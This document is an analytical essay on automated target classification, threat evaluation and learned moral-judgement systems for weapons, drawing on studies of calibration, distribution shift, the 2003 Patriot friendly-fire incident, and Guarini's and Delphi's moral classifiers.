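A crew needs to know more than a target's class to decide what to deal with first. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's defence research agency, describes the factors usually used to rank threats to a warship. Capability is the target's ability to do damage, which software can often deduce once it has identified the type. Proximity covers distance and time. Intent is whether the target means to attack.

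Estimating proximity is mostly a matter of geometry. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second will reach its closest point to the ship, 3 kilometres away, in 40 seconds, it would need another 10 seconds to turn and cover the remaining distance. Its "time before hit" is therefore 50 seconds, and a similar missile with a time of 30 seconds would rank as a greater threat.

Intent is much harder to judge, and Hammond calls its assessment "largely subjective". Clues include the political climate, whether the target's fire-control radar is on, whether it is following its flight plan, and whether it answers an "identify friend or foe" (IFF) signal, an electronic query that friendly aircraft reply to automatically. The simplest software combines these clues with if-then rules. One of Hammond's examples assigns threat level 3 to an aircraft that has no flight plan and is not manoeuvring evasively.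 This rule is easy to understand, but it treats both facts as certain, and sensor data rarely justify that certainty.

A Bayesian network replaces the yes-or-no answers with probabilities. In Hammond's worked example, there is a 90 per cent chance that a target is capable of doing damage. If it is capable, there is a 70 per cent chance that it is hostile, and if it isn't, a 20 per cent chance. The example then assigns a probability of being a threat to each combination: 1.0 if the target is both capable and hostile, 0.1 if it is only capable, 0.2 if it is only hostile, and 0 if it is neither. Adding up the four cases gives

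P(threat) = 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.661

or 66.1 per cent. The three decimal places are less impressive than they look. If an officer thinks that a capable target is hostile with a probability of 30 per cent instead of 70, the same calculation gives 33.7 per cent. The most subjective number in the model therefore has a very large effect on the answer, but at least it is visible and another officer can dispute it.

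Hammond prefers a third method, the evidential network, because a Bayesian network cannot distinguish evidence that two outcomes are equally likely from a complete lack of evidence. Suppose an officer is between 70 and 90 per cent confident that a target with an active fire-control radar will launch a weapon. An evidential network assigns 0.70 to a launch and 0.10 to no launch, and leaves 0.20 uncommitted. The mathematics is more complex, but the uncommitted 0.20 keeps the officer's ignorance visible in the result.

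*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) combines learned classifiers with written rules. The classifiers estimate an aircraft's type from short stretches of data on its speed, altitude, turn rate and radar reflection. Bombers and airliners have similar values, so when the classifiers can't separate them, the system reports "bomber or airliner" instead of guessing. A second stage groups the types into low, medium and high threat and checks three rules from a manual of fighter tactics: whether the target is getting closer, whether it is pointing at the pilot's aircraft, and whether a target behind that aircraft is flying in broadly the same direction. A decision tree, which is a branching series of tests, uses these results to label the target hostile, non-hostile or suspicious.

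The system classified eight types of target with 88 per cent accuracy and their intent with 93 per cent. Intent may have been easier to classify because the data were simulated. The 93 per cent figure measures agreement with the simulation's labels, in which "hostile" corresponds to a pattern of flight. A real airliner whose route happens to lead towards a fighter could satisfy the first two rules without intent to attack. Bhutia and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of intent used their own private datasets and defined intent differently, so nobody can compare their results directly.

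An engineer could train a neural network to produce the whole threat score. The network might find useful combinations of clues that nobody had thought to write down, such as a slight change of speed that matters only at a certain altitude. But it would need examples with correct scores, and for intent these hardly exist. *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* says the difficulty arises because individual minds are unique and the relevant attributes may be hard to measure or even define. A network trained on officers' scores would learn their judgements, including their mistakes. If the scores came from past engagements, the most important cases would be missing, because once a ship has destroyed an aircraft, nobody can find out whether it would have turned away harmlessly.

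### Recognising a tank and judging a person

The labels are also the main reason a network that recognises tanks well may be little help with people. A T-72 tank is a T-72 in every photograph, but whether a person is a fighter depends on membership of an armed group or on what the person is doing, and the evidence may be outside the picture. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding sheep, and a fighter may be carrying nothing.

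In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on military footage. They scored them by average precision, which combines the share of a detector's boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that it finds. A perfect score is 100 per cent. On the strictest version of this measure, no detector scored above 60 per cent except at finding people who appeared large in the image. The detectors labelled objects only as "person" or "vehicle", so they could not establish whether a person was a lawful target, and Liezenga and colleagues say that a human operator would have to assess how threatening each person or vehicle was.

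Surrender is especially hard to recognise because it is an action, often completed within a few seconds. A network could learn to recognise raised hands in video, but people also raise their hands to wave or to steady a load on their head. Real footage of surrender is scarce, so engineers would probably have to train the network on footage of actors, whose gestures are likely to be clearer than those of someone frightened or wounded.

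A network that detects surrender might still be useful for holding fire. If it wrongly detects a possible surrender, the robot misses a shot that the law would have allowed. Treating the lack of a detection as permission to fire seems much harder to defend, because the robot may kill someone who was surrendering in a way the network did not recognise. However, an enemy who learned that the robot holds fire when it detects surrender could fake the gesture.

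### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 91 per cent of the objects it labels with a confidence of 0.91 should belong to the class it gave. Arkin's governor fires only if the confidence λ reaches a threshold τ, and a planner who sets τ at 0.90 would presumably expect no more than about one label in ten at that level to be wrong. If the classifier is overconfident, the real proportion of wrong labels could be much higher.

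Engineers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They collect n test results, sort them into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 vehicles in a test, and the results are grouped into two bins by confidence. The upper bin has 60 vehicles with a mean confidence of 0.95, but the classifier labels only 51 of them correctly, or 85 per cent. The lower bin has 40 vehicles with a mean confidence of 0.70, and the classifier labels 26 correctly, or 65 per cent. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. The gap is ten points in the upper bin, which matters most for a weapon because the robot may fire only on high-confidence labels.

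Engineers can often reduce overconfidence after training by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. In the valley example, a temperature of 2 would reduce the carrier's score from 0.91 to 0.70. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier makes just as many mistakes, but some of them will now fall below the threshold, along with some correct labels.

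A low calibration error does not make a classifier useful. In a crowd of 1,000 people that includes 20 fighters, software that labelled everyone "civilian" with a confidence of 0.98 would be perfectly calibrated but would never find a fighter. Calibration also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Engineers choose the temperature using images they already have, which does not ensure that confidence will fall by the right amount when the robot moves to a different landscape.

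### Rare targets and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about half the people it flags if its targets are rare. In a crowd of 20 fighters and 980 civilians, a classifier with a sensitivity of 95 per cent flags 95 per cent of the fighters, or 19 people. If its specificity is 98 per cent, it correctly leaves 98 per cent of the civilians unflagged but flags the other 2 per cent, or about 20 people.

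| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| Total | about 39 | about 961 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right about nearly 98 per cent of the crowd, yet roughly half of the people it flags are civilians. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(fighter | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.49

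The share of flagged people who are fighters depends heavily on how many fighters are present. If the crowd contained 200 fighters, the same classifier would flag 190 of them and 16 civilians, so about 92 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. A manufacturer that tested its classifier on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians could truthfully report excellent results, but they would be a poor guide to its performance in a market town, where most people are civilians.

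Checking each flagged person a second time would probably repeat mistakes from the first check. A farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle in a thermal image will probably look much the same a second later. A different kind of sensor, or a person with other information, would be more likely to catch the error. If the second check had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 18 of the fighters and, on average, fewer than one civilian.

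Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more fighters. Deciding how many missed fighters an army should accept to avoid flagging one civilian is a moral and legal choice, but it may appear in the software only as the value of τ.

### New terrain, weather and disguise

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. The best-known radar benchmark, MSTAR, contains almost none. It covers ten military vehicles in similar surroundings, and in its standard test the radar's downward angle differs by only two degrees between the training and test images. Networks now score about 99 per cent on it, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such benchmarks may no longer reflect the difficulties of real use.

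*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a more demanding dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. The network correctly classified 96.8 per cent of new images from the training scenes but only 22.8 per cent of images from the other scenes, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

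Shaya found part of the cause by erasing either the vehicle or everything around it. A network that received only the background still identified 75.6 per cent of the missing vehicles in the training scenes, because the ground around a vehicle was a clue to its type. In the new scenes that clue was nearly worthless, and accuracy fell to 6.9 per cent. A network that received only the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent in the new scenes, somewhat better than one that received the full image. Researchers have used explanation methods to find similar shortcuts on MSTAR. A larger network, already trained by other researchers on about 180,000 radar images, did no better in the new scenes, scoring 16.8 per cent.

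A network would stay calibrated through a change like this only if its average confidence dropped from about 0.97 to about 0.23 as soon as the network left the training scenes. Shaya did not measure whether this happened.

Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the steepness of the radar's view. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. In another test, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had such images, mostly because the network mistook them for the types it had learned at that angle. All of these vehicles were civilian, but an army may well have plenty of images of enemy armour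 and few of local farm machinery, and the same effect could then cause a network to classify tractors as troop carriers.

Disguise has a smaller but still large effect. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on seven of those types, using 190 ordinary photographs and 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Its average precision fell from 86.6 on the ordinary photographs to 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. Branches and netting reduced precision the most because they break up a vehicle's outline. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

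Stein and colleagues recovered some of this loss by using an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9. Simply drawing black bars across the vehicles raised it to 62.6. Neither change made the detector noticeably worse on ordinary vehicles. The method looks practical, but it recovered less than half of the loss, even though the researchers knew which kinds of camouflage the test would include.

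Liezenga and colleagues' study also covers weather and terrain. They collected 3,316 frames from 80 videos, including some from a snowy site in Norway and some from rainy France. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. The measure penalises badly placed boxes as well as missed vehicles, so this score doesn't mean that the detector missed seven vehicles in ten. Some detectors lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter to a crew. The detectors also hadn't been trained on the new footage. But on small objects in aerial footage, which is what a drone usually records, none of them reached 10 per cent on the stricter measure.

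More training data helped only on test images that resembled it. After the researchers trained one of the detectors further on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, its score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on aerial images but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on images taken from the ground. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that aerial detectors get worse in new regions, where road layouts, vehicle types and lighting differ. Detectors that use thermal cameras have the same problem because thermal images vary with the sensor, weather, flight altitude and time of day (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026).

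These results do not predict any particular weapon's error rate, because the tests were deliberately hard and Stein and colleagues had very little training data. An army with many images of its own could probably do much better. But the results show that a single accuracy figure is almost meaningless unless the manufacturer also states the terrain, viewing angle and types of vehicle in the test.

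### Deliberate deception

An adversary can also search for changes to an input that make a network fail. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, and the changes may be so slight that a person would ignore or not notice them. Zhou and colleagues list such manipulation among the threats to radar recognition, alongside jamming and other signal interference.

Ordinary testing gives little protection against deception, because it measures how often a classifier fails on typical cases, and an enemy won't limit itself to those. If a classifier is wrong about one vehicle in a thousand and the enemy discovers what is unusual about that vehicle, the enemy can try to give all its vehicles the same feature. Deception can also endanger civilians indirectly. An army that keeps losing shots to it may lower the classifier's threshold or broaden its target profiles, and the robot will then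 fire on more objects that only roughly resemble a target.

A real weapon is harder to deceive than a program that is shown a fixed image, because a deceptive change has to work from different distances and angles, and perhaps on radar as well as on camera. Using several sensors makes an attack more difficult but can't rule one out. Decoys and painted ships have fooled people for centuries, but a decoy that fools one lookout may not fool the next, whereas identical copies of a network will all make the same mistake when given the same input.

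### Phalanx, Patriot and the limits of readable rules

Written classification rules can also misidentify a target. Air defence systems have long used such rules, and one failure is well documented. The Phalanx gun, which entered service with the US Navy in 1980, defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that the gun searches for objects, evaluates the threat, tracks and fires at a target, and checks whether it has destroyed it, all without operator input during the engagement. More than twenty other states have adopted it. Over open water, a missile can be identified fairly well from its speed and course.

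On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery operating in crowded airspace shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The track met all the classification criteria, so they launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

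The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the causes included the failure of the Tornado's IFF, weak rules of engagement and the "wide classification criteria" in Patriot's software. According to a passage of the Ministry's findings reproduced in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the Tornado's flight profile matched them as it began its descent towards its base. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

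The software had applied its rules correctly, because the Tornado met the criteria, but those criteria also fit a friendly jet coming in to land. Narrower criteria, however, might have missed an unusual missile. The base rate probably mattered too, because friendly aircraft must have flown past the battery far more often than Iraqi anti-radiation missiles did.

Human involvement did not prevent the mistake. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" and connects this with its communications equipment, so the phrase seems to mean that the battery was working on its own, not that it fired by itself. The battery's crew decided to launch, but most of their information came from the symbol and the lack of an IFF response. The Tornado's crew had no reason to suspect a fault, because their IFF appeared to be working normally.

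Patriot batteries also shot down a US fighter, bringing the number of deaths to three, and wrongly tracked another, which bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The batteries appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same campaign. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy, that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, and that the battery could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

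Readable rules helped investigators after the Patriot shot down the Tornado, because they could compare the classification criteria with Iraq's known weapons and identify what was wrong. People could also have read the criteria before the war, but that did not save the crew. If a neural network had classified the Tornado, investigators could have replayed the radar track and varied its speed or descent until the label changed, provided that the battery had recorded the data. They might have reached the same conclusion, but they would have had to infer the criterion from the network's behaviour.

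### What is known about neural networks in fielded weapons

Far less is public about neural target recognition in the weapons that armed forces were using in 2025 and 2026. Phalanx and Patriot have classified targets automatically for decades, but this is not evidence that neural networks are in service. Sari writes that machine learning is only beginning to extend autonomous targeting to a wider set of targets and places, and that its use is likely to spread.

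Defence manufacturers are clearly interested. Liezenga and colleagues included engineers from Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, and the European Defence Fund paid for the project. But the team tested public software, which they say they never intended for operational use, and concluded that a capable system still needs training on military data. Only project members can use the footage, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

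A manufacturer that says a drone has "AI target recognition" could mean that it is a decision-support system, that it is an autonomous weapon, or that it stays pointed at a vehicle after the operator has selected it, which is useful if jamming cuts the radio link. A video of a drone hitting a tank could show any of the three. It also shows only one success, not how many attempts were made or how many other vehicles the network would have labelled as tanks.

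Convincing evidence of a classifier's accuracy would include the number of errors for each type of object, such as civilian vehicles and people, in specified terrain and weather. The tests would also have to be run on the hardware that the weapon carries. Zhou and colleagues note that drones and satellites have limited memory, computing power and electricity, while Liezenga and colleagues found that larger networks generally outperformed smaller ones. A manufacturer that reports results from a large network on a laboratory computer may therefore be describing a better classifier than the one in the drone.

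## Neural networks trained to judge moral cases

A neural network could also do the ethical module's job of deciding whether to permit a strike. Engineers would train it on situations that people had already judged, without writing down the rules behind those judgements.

Researchers have trained neural networks to judge everyday moral cases. The best-known examples come from philosophy and language research rather than weapons development, but they give some idea of what a learned ethical module could do and how it might fail.

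### Moral judgement without principles

The case for learning ethics from examples draws on a dispute about whether morality depends on principles. Moral generalists think morality is best understood through principles, such as "keep your promises", and moral particularists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the most prominent argument for particularism is based on holism about reasons, the view that the same feature can count differently in different contexts. For example, a remark's humor may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral.

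Killing in self-defence is a harder example. A generalist can refine "killing is wrong" into "killing is wrong except in self-defence" to allow for this case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a particularist may reach the same verdict but will attribute it to the features of the particular killing, not to the refined principle.

Jonathan Dancy, who defends an especially radical form of particularism, faced the objection that nobody could learn right from wrong without principles. In 1999 he suggested that neural networks might show how such learning is possible. A network adjusts its weights by a mathematical rule, without being given any moral rules.

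If Dancy is right, any written list of constraints, including the one in Arkin's governor, will eventually give the wrong answer in some case, and a network trained on good judgements might handle that case better. If he is wrong, the network may only be learning principles that people could have written down, and storing them in weights where they are hard to read.

### Jack, Jill and 59 training cases

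The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a series of small networks, one of which he describes in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). His aim was to understand how humans reason, not to develop weapons, though in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) he mentions autonomous combat systems as one reason people might want to model ethics on a computer.

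In every case, one of two people, Jack and Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case also includes motives or consequences, drawn from six possible motives and eight possible consequences. These include revenge, self-defence, saving many innocent lives and gaining "freedom from an imposed burden". The last comes from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect you to a sick violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to treat allowing someone to die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible.

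The network receives a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and then a consequence. Each phrase is a list of eight numbers. Because the network has to remember the earlier phrases, Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal values back in with each new phrase:

hₜ = σ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current phrase, hₜ is a list of 24 internal values, hₜ₋₁ is the same list after the previous phrase, and W and U are tables of weights. A single output unit gives the verdict, with a target of 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

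Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In "straight" training, the target stayed at zero until the network had received the whole case. In "subcase" training, the network also had to classify the case while still receiving it. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked on some networks that straight training could not train. Guarini could not reliably train the network with fewer than its 24 internal units.

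He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. The 2013 paper gives no overall accuracy, but it gives results for the cases about imposed burdens. Four training cases and 33 test cases involved killing to escape a burden, and the network classified all of them as impermissible. Another four training cases and 33 test cases involved letting someone die to escape a burden, and the network classified all of them as permissible. The network therefore learned a distinction from eight examples and applied it to 66 new cases, although each new case recombined phrases from the same short list.

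It could not go beyond that list. Guarini gives the examples of one person raping another and one person enslaving another. The two descriptions have no phrase in common, but someone who understands autonomy can see that both acts violate it. A network that had never encountered autonomy in training would need further training before it could use the idea, even if another program detected the violation and reported it. A military version trained on cases about hospitals and schools would have the same problem with a dam that holds back water above a village. A written set of rules might omit the dam too, but a lawyer reading it could notice the omission and add a rule.

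The order of the phrases can also affect the verdict. In *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, Guarini and Benko (2016) compared a network whose verdicts could depend on order with one whose verdicts could not. The order-sensitive network learned better and handled noisy inputs better. This trade-off may be acceptable in a model of human thinking, but in a weapon it could mean that the verdict depends on whether camera data showing a truck arrives before map data showing a school.

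### Similar cases inside the network

After training, Guarini examined how the network represented the cases internally. The 24 internal values at the end of a case define a point in a 24-dimensional space, where cases with similar representations lie close together. Guarini used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and plotted all 326 cases as coloured cones. The position, size, direction and colours of each cone together represented 14 dimensions.

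The direction of greatest variation separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible side. Self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering generally moved it the other way. The training data did not specify which cases resembled each other, so this arrangement was a by-product of learning to classify them.

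To measure how close a case was to each group, Guarini used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out a group is:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the case, μ is the centre of the group and S describes the group's spread in each direction. In one dimension, this is the ordinary distance divided by the standard deviation. If a case lies 4 units from the centres of two groups, and their standard deviations are 4 and 1, its distances are 1 and 4. It fits the first group much better, although both centres are equally far away.

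By this measure, a case of killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, yet the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini attributes this to the network's two sets of weights. The first set, which produces the internal values, gives freedom from the burden more influence than killing. The second set, which turns those values into a verdict, reverses this.

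This result suggests that listing the most similar training cases may not explain a learned verdict. An investigator who looked up this case's neighbours inside the network could find mostly permissible acts, even though the network judged this one impermissible. If a network of 57 units can have this problem, a much larger one could too.

### Why the network does not support a strong particularism

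Guarini distinguishes total from contributory moral standards. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, every killing is wrong. If it is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. A strong particularist rejects both kinds of standard.

Guarini thinks contributory standards best describe his network. When he gave it "Jack kills Jill" with nothing added, a case he had never directly trained it on, it output "impermissible". When he replaced the verb with a meaningless placeholder and added that freedom from an imposed burden resulted, it output "permissible". Each feature seems to push the verdict in its own direction, and the stronger push determines the combined verdict. If the network instead treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why the parts also have steady effects on where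 other cases lie.

Guarini also argues more generally that if killing had no standing tendency to count against an act, and its significance arose afresh in each combination of features, someone who had learned a thousand cases would have nothing to apply to the next one. They would need to store every verdict separately, as in a lookup table. Dancy's view partly escapes this argument because it allows features a "default" direction that context can reverse. But Guarini doubts that context switches off killing's usual direction as readily as this view permits. Suppose a man is stuck in the mouth of a cave and everyone inside will die unless they kill him. Even if killing him is permissible, the case is more like one in which they only have to wound him badly than one in which they only have to ask him to move, because the killing still counts against the act.

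Guarini is still not a strict generalist, because he accepts that the strength of a consideration may depend on more circumstances than anyone could list. For example, planning makes a bank robber's killings worse, but it may make an army's killings less bad if the army is defending its country and plans carefully to stay within the laws of war. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* focuses on "surveyable" standards, which are short and simple enough for people to use.

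The network is weak evidence about human morality. Guarini chose the features and the correct answers, and if those answers reflect a weighing of features, a network that learns them will probably weigh features too. He calls his analysis preliminary, says that another measure of distance might change which cases count as similar, and does not assume that larger networks would behave the same way. Still, his results undercut one reason for preferring a network. Dancy suggested that a network might judge well without general standards, but this one behaves as if it had some, though they are harder to read than explicitly stated ones.

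### The argument for decision trees

If a learned module ends up with something like standards anyway, engineers could choose a learning method that leaves those standards readable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are often cited for this view. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they imagine a bank whose software approves fewer and fewer black applicants for mortgages, although it is not given the applicants' race. It may be nearly impossible to discover why if the software is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor might find that it uses addresses in poor areas as a stand-in for race.

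A military module could pick up a similar stand-in. Suppose engineers train it on past decisions to approve or reject strikes, and one unusually permissive commander made most of the decisions in the northern district. The module may learn to approve strikes more readily there. A reviewer could find and question this bias in a decision tree, where "Is the target in the northern district?" would appear as a step, but in a neural network it would be spread over many weights.

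Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want any algorithm that takes over a social function to be predictable to the people it governs, and compare this with *stare decisis*, the principle that courts follow their earlier decisions. This is not an additional argument for trees, since a neural network with frozen weights is just as consistent. The tree's advantage is that people can work out its answer to a new case by following the branches, without running it.

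That advantage shrinks as the tree grows. A tree with up to 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have about a million endpoints, too many for anyone to read, though an investigator can still read the questions that led to one strike. Trees may also be less accurate. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) includes the view that readable methods such as trees usually predict less well than neural networks. This objection is still serious for images, but it is weaker for an ethical module that receives a few dozen labelled facts, which a tree may handle well enough. Arkin prefers logic to neural networks out of much the same concern for explanation, but a readable tree learned from examples can still contain a rule that no lawyer would accept.

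In *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014), Christopher Santos-Lang sorts machines into four types: those that follow fixed rules, those that learn whatever has succeeded so far, those that generate novelty, and those that respond mainly to their closest relations. The paper proposes modelling software on successful teams, which mix such types. *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics* (2015) likewise suggests diverse teams of machines instead of many copies of one. Santos-Lang is sometimes said to have answered Bostrom and Yudkowsky by defending neural networks, but the 2014 paper does not compare neural networks with decision trees.

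The useful part of this idea for a weapon is that different modules may make different mistakes. If a rule-based module and a learned one each wrongly permit 5 per cent of unlawful strikes, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree would let through only 0.25 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because both modules may receive the same wrong label from the same classifier. Santos-Lang also wants software to be capable of "intractable disagreement", which is a reasonable aim in a debate but leaves a commander with two verdicts and no way to choose between them.

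### From Jack and Jill to Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021 alongside a preprint, accepted ordinary sentences, whereas Guarini's network needed a hand-made code for every phrase. Its developers started with a language model that already had some training in common-sense reasoning. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains more than 1.6 million moral judgements compiled from several existing datasets of short rules of thumb, described situations and conversations.

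According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's judgements matched people's about nine times in ten. It could also take some account of context. It judged ignoring a phone call from the boss "bad", even during workdays, but gave a different verdict if the person was in a meeting. Particularists emphasise this kind of sensitivity, and Delphi showed it on a scale far beyond Guarini's 14 motives and consequences. But its developers also reported that it had trouble with acts that might be illegal, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry, which is a bad sign for a module that would have to apply law.

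Members of the public soon found stranger errors. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* describes a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil in which Delphi rejected killing one person to save another, accepted killing one to save 100, and then rejected killing one to save 101. No plausible moral view treats the 101st life as a reason against the act. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending either $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" and objected only at $15 billion. Proportionality requires sensible responses to numerical changes like these.

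A classifier can also fail by not changing its answer when it should. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* tested this on classifiers trained on Moral Stories, one of the datasets that went into the Norm Bank. The researchers edited the descriptions so that the right answer changed, sometimes altering only three to five words. Accuracy fell from 99.8 per cent to as low as 51 per cent, about the same as guessing between two answers. Adding wording that implied a particular verdict, without changing the facts, reduced accuracy to 77 per cent. Pairing a situation with a misleading social norm reduced it only to 98.8 per cent.

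The 99.8 per cent score establishes little because the test used familiar material. A small change in wording, from "the driver is armed" to "the driver was armed yesterday", may mean that the driver is a protected civilian rather than a lawful target. A module that had learned to associate "driver" and "armed" with approval could miss the difference. The same study recommends training models to ask for more context, which seems sensible for any military version, since a robot can often wait or move to get a better view.

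### Whose judgements does the network learn?

More data might make Delphi's errors rarer, but it would not settle whose verdicts the system should reproduce. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the research, describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has limited awareness of other cultures and reproduces widespread biases. Their description is much more modest than "moral machine", the label that accompanied the launch, according to the Carnegie Council.

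Predicting what people think is right is different from judging what is right. Taylor Olson, a researcher at Northwestern University, argues that systems which learn ethics purely from human testimony have to "get lucky with ethical inputs". If the people who supply the labels share a prejudice, the network will learn it and score well for doing so. Olson proposes giving such systems some basic norms that feedback cannot remove.

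The problem would be worse in war, because soldiers, civilians living near a target and the opposing state's lawyers may all judge the same strike differently, and an army would probably collect labels only from its own people. Engineers would also have to combine conflicting labels. If six of ten military lawyers approve a strike, a majority vote records "permitted", as it would if all ten had approved. A network trained on that label could not learn that the lawyers disagreed. Engineers could train it on the proportion of approvals instead, but someone would then have to decide whether 60 per cent approval is enough to permit a strike.

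### What a classifier would need before it could apply IHL

Military use would first require different training cases. Guarini's network receives phrases such as "self-defence" and "many innocents suffer", and Delphi receives a sentence written by a person, so someone has already interpreted the situation for both. On a battlefield, the principle of distinction mostly requires deciding who is "innocent". A military module would have to start from uncertain sensor reports, such as a carrier detected with a confidence of 0.91 and perhaps three people standing near it, and its training cases would need to contain the same kinds of uncertainty and error.

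The labels would have to be based on law, because ordinary moral opinion and IHL overlap but differ on important points. IHL generally allows soldiers to attack sleeping enemy soldiers, which many people would find troubling, and a gunner's desire for revenge does not by itself make a lawful target unlawful. Reviewers would also need to label each strike using only what the attacker could have known beforehand. Proportionality concerns expected harm, and reviewers who knew how many civilians had died might teach the network to judge results instead.

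The ban on directing attacks at civilians works like one of Guarini's total standards, because no military advantage can outweigh it. Proportionality is closer to a contributory standard, since it weighs civilian harm against military advantage. A network that learns both from examples may treat the ban as just another heavy weight, which a large enough military advantage could overcome. Testers might never try an advantage that large. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to compare a strike with the available alternatives, such as using a smaller weapon or striking at a later hour. A classifier that judges one proposed strike at a time cannot make that comparison unless engineers also supply the alternatives.

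Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will achieve full moral competence but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case matters less. Some parts of IHL may fit that description. A module could plausibly learn to recognise that a proposed strike falls inside a marked hospital compound, though a written rule would do this more simply and reliably. For the parts that are hard to write as rules, especially proportionality, good labels would be scarcest and lawyers would disagree most.

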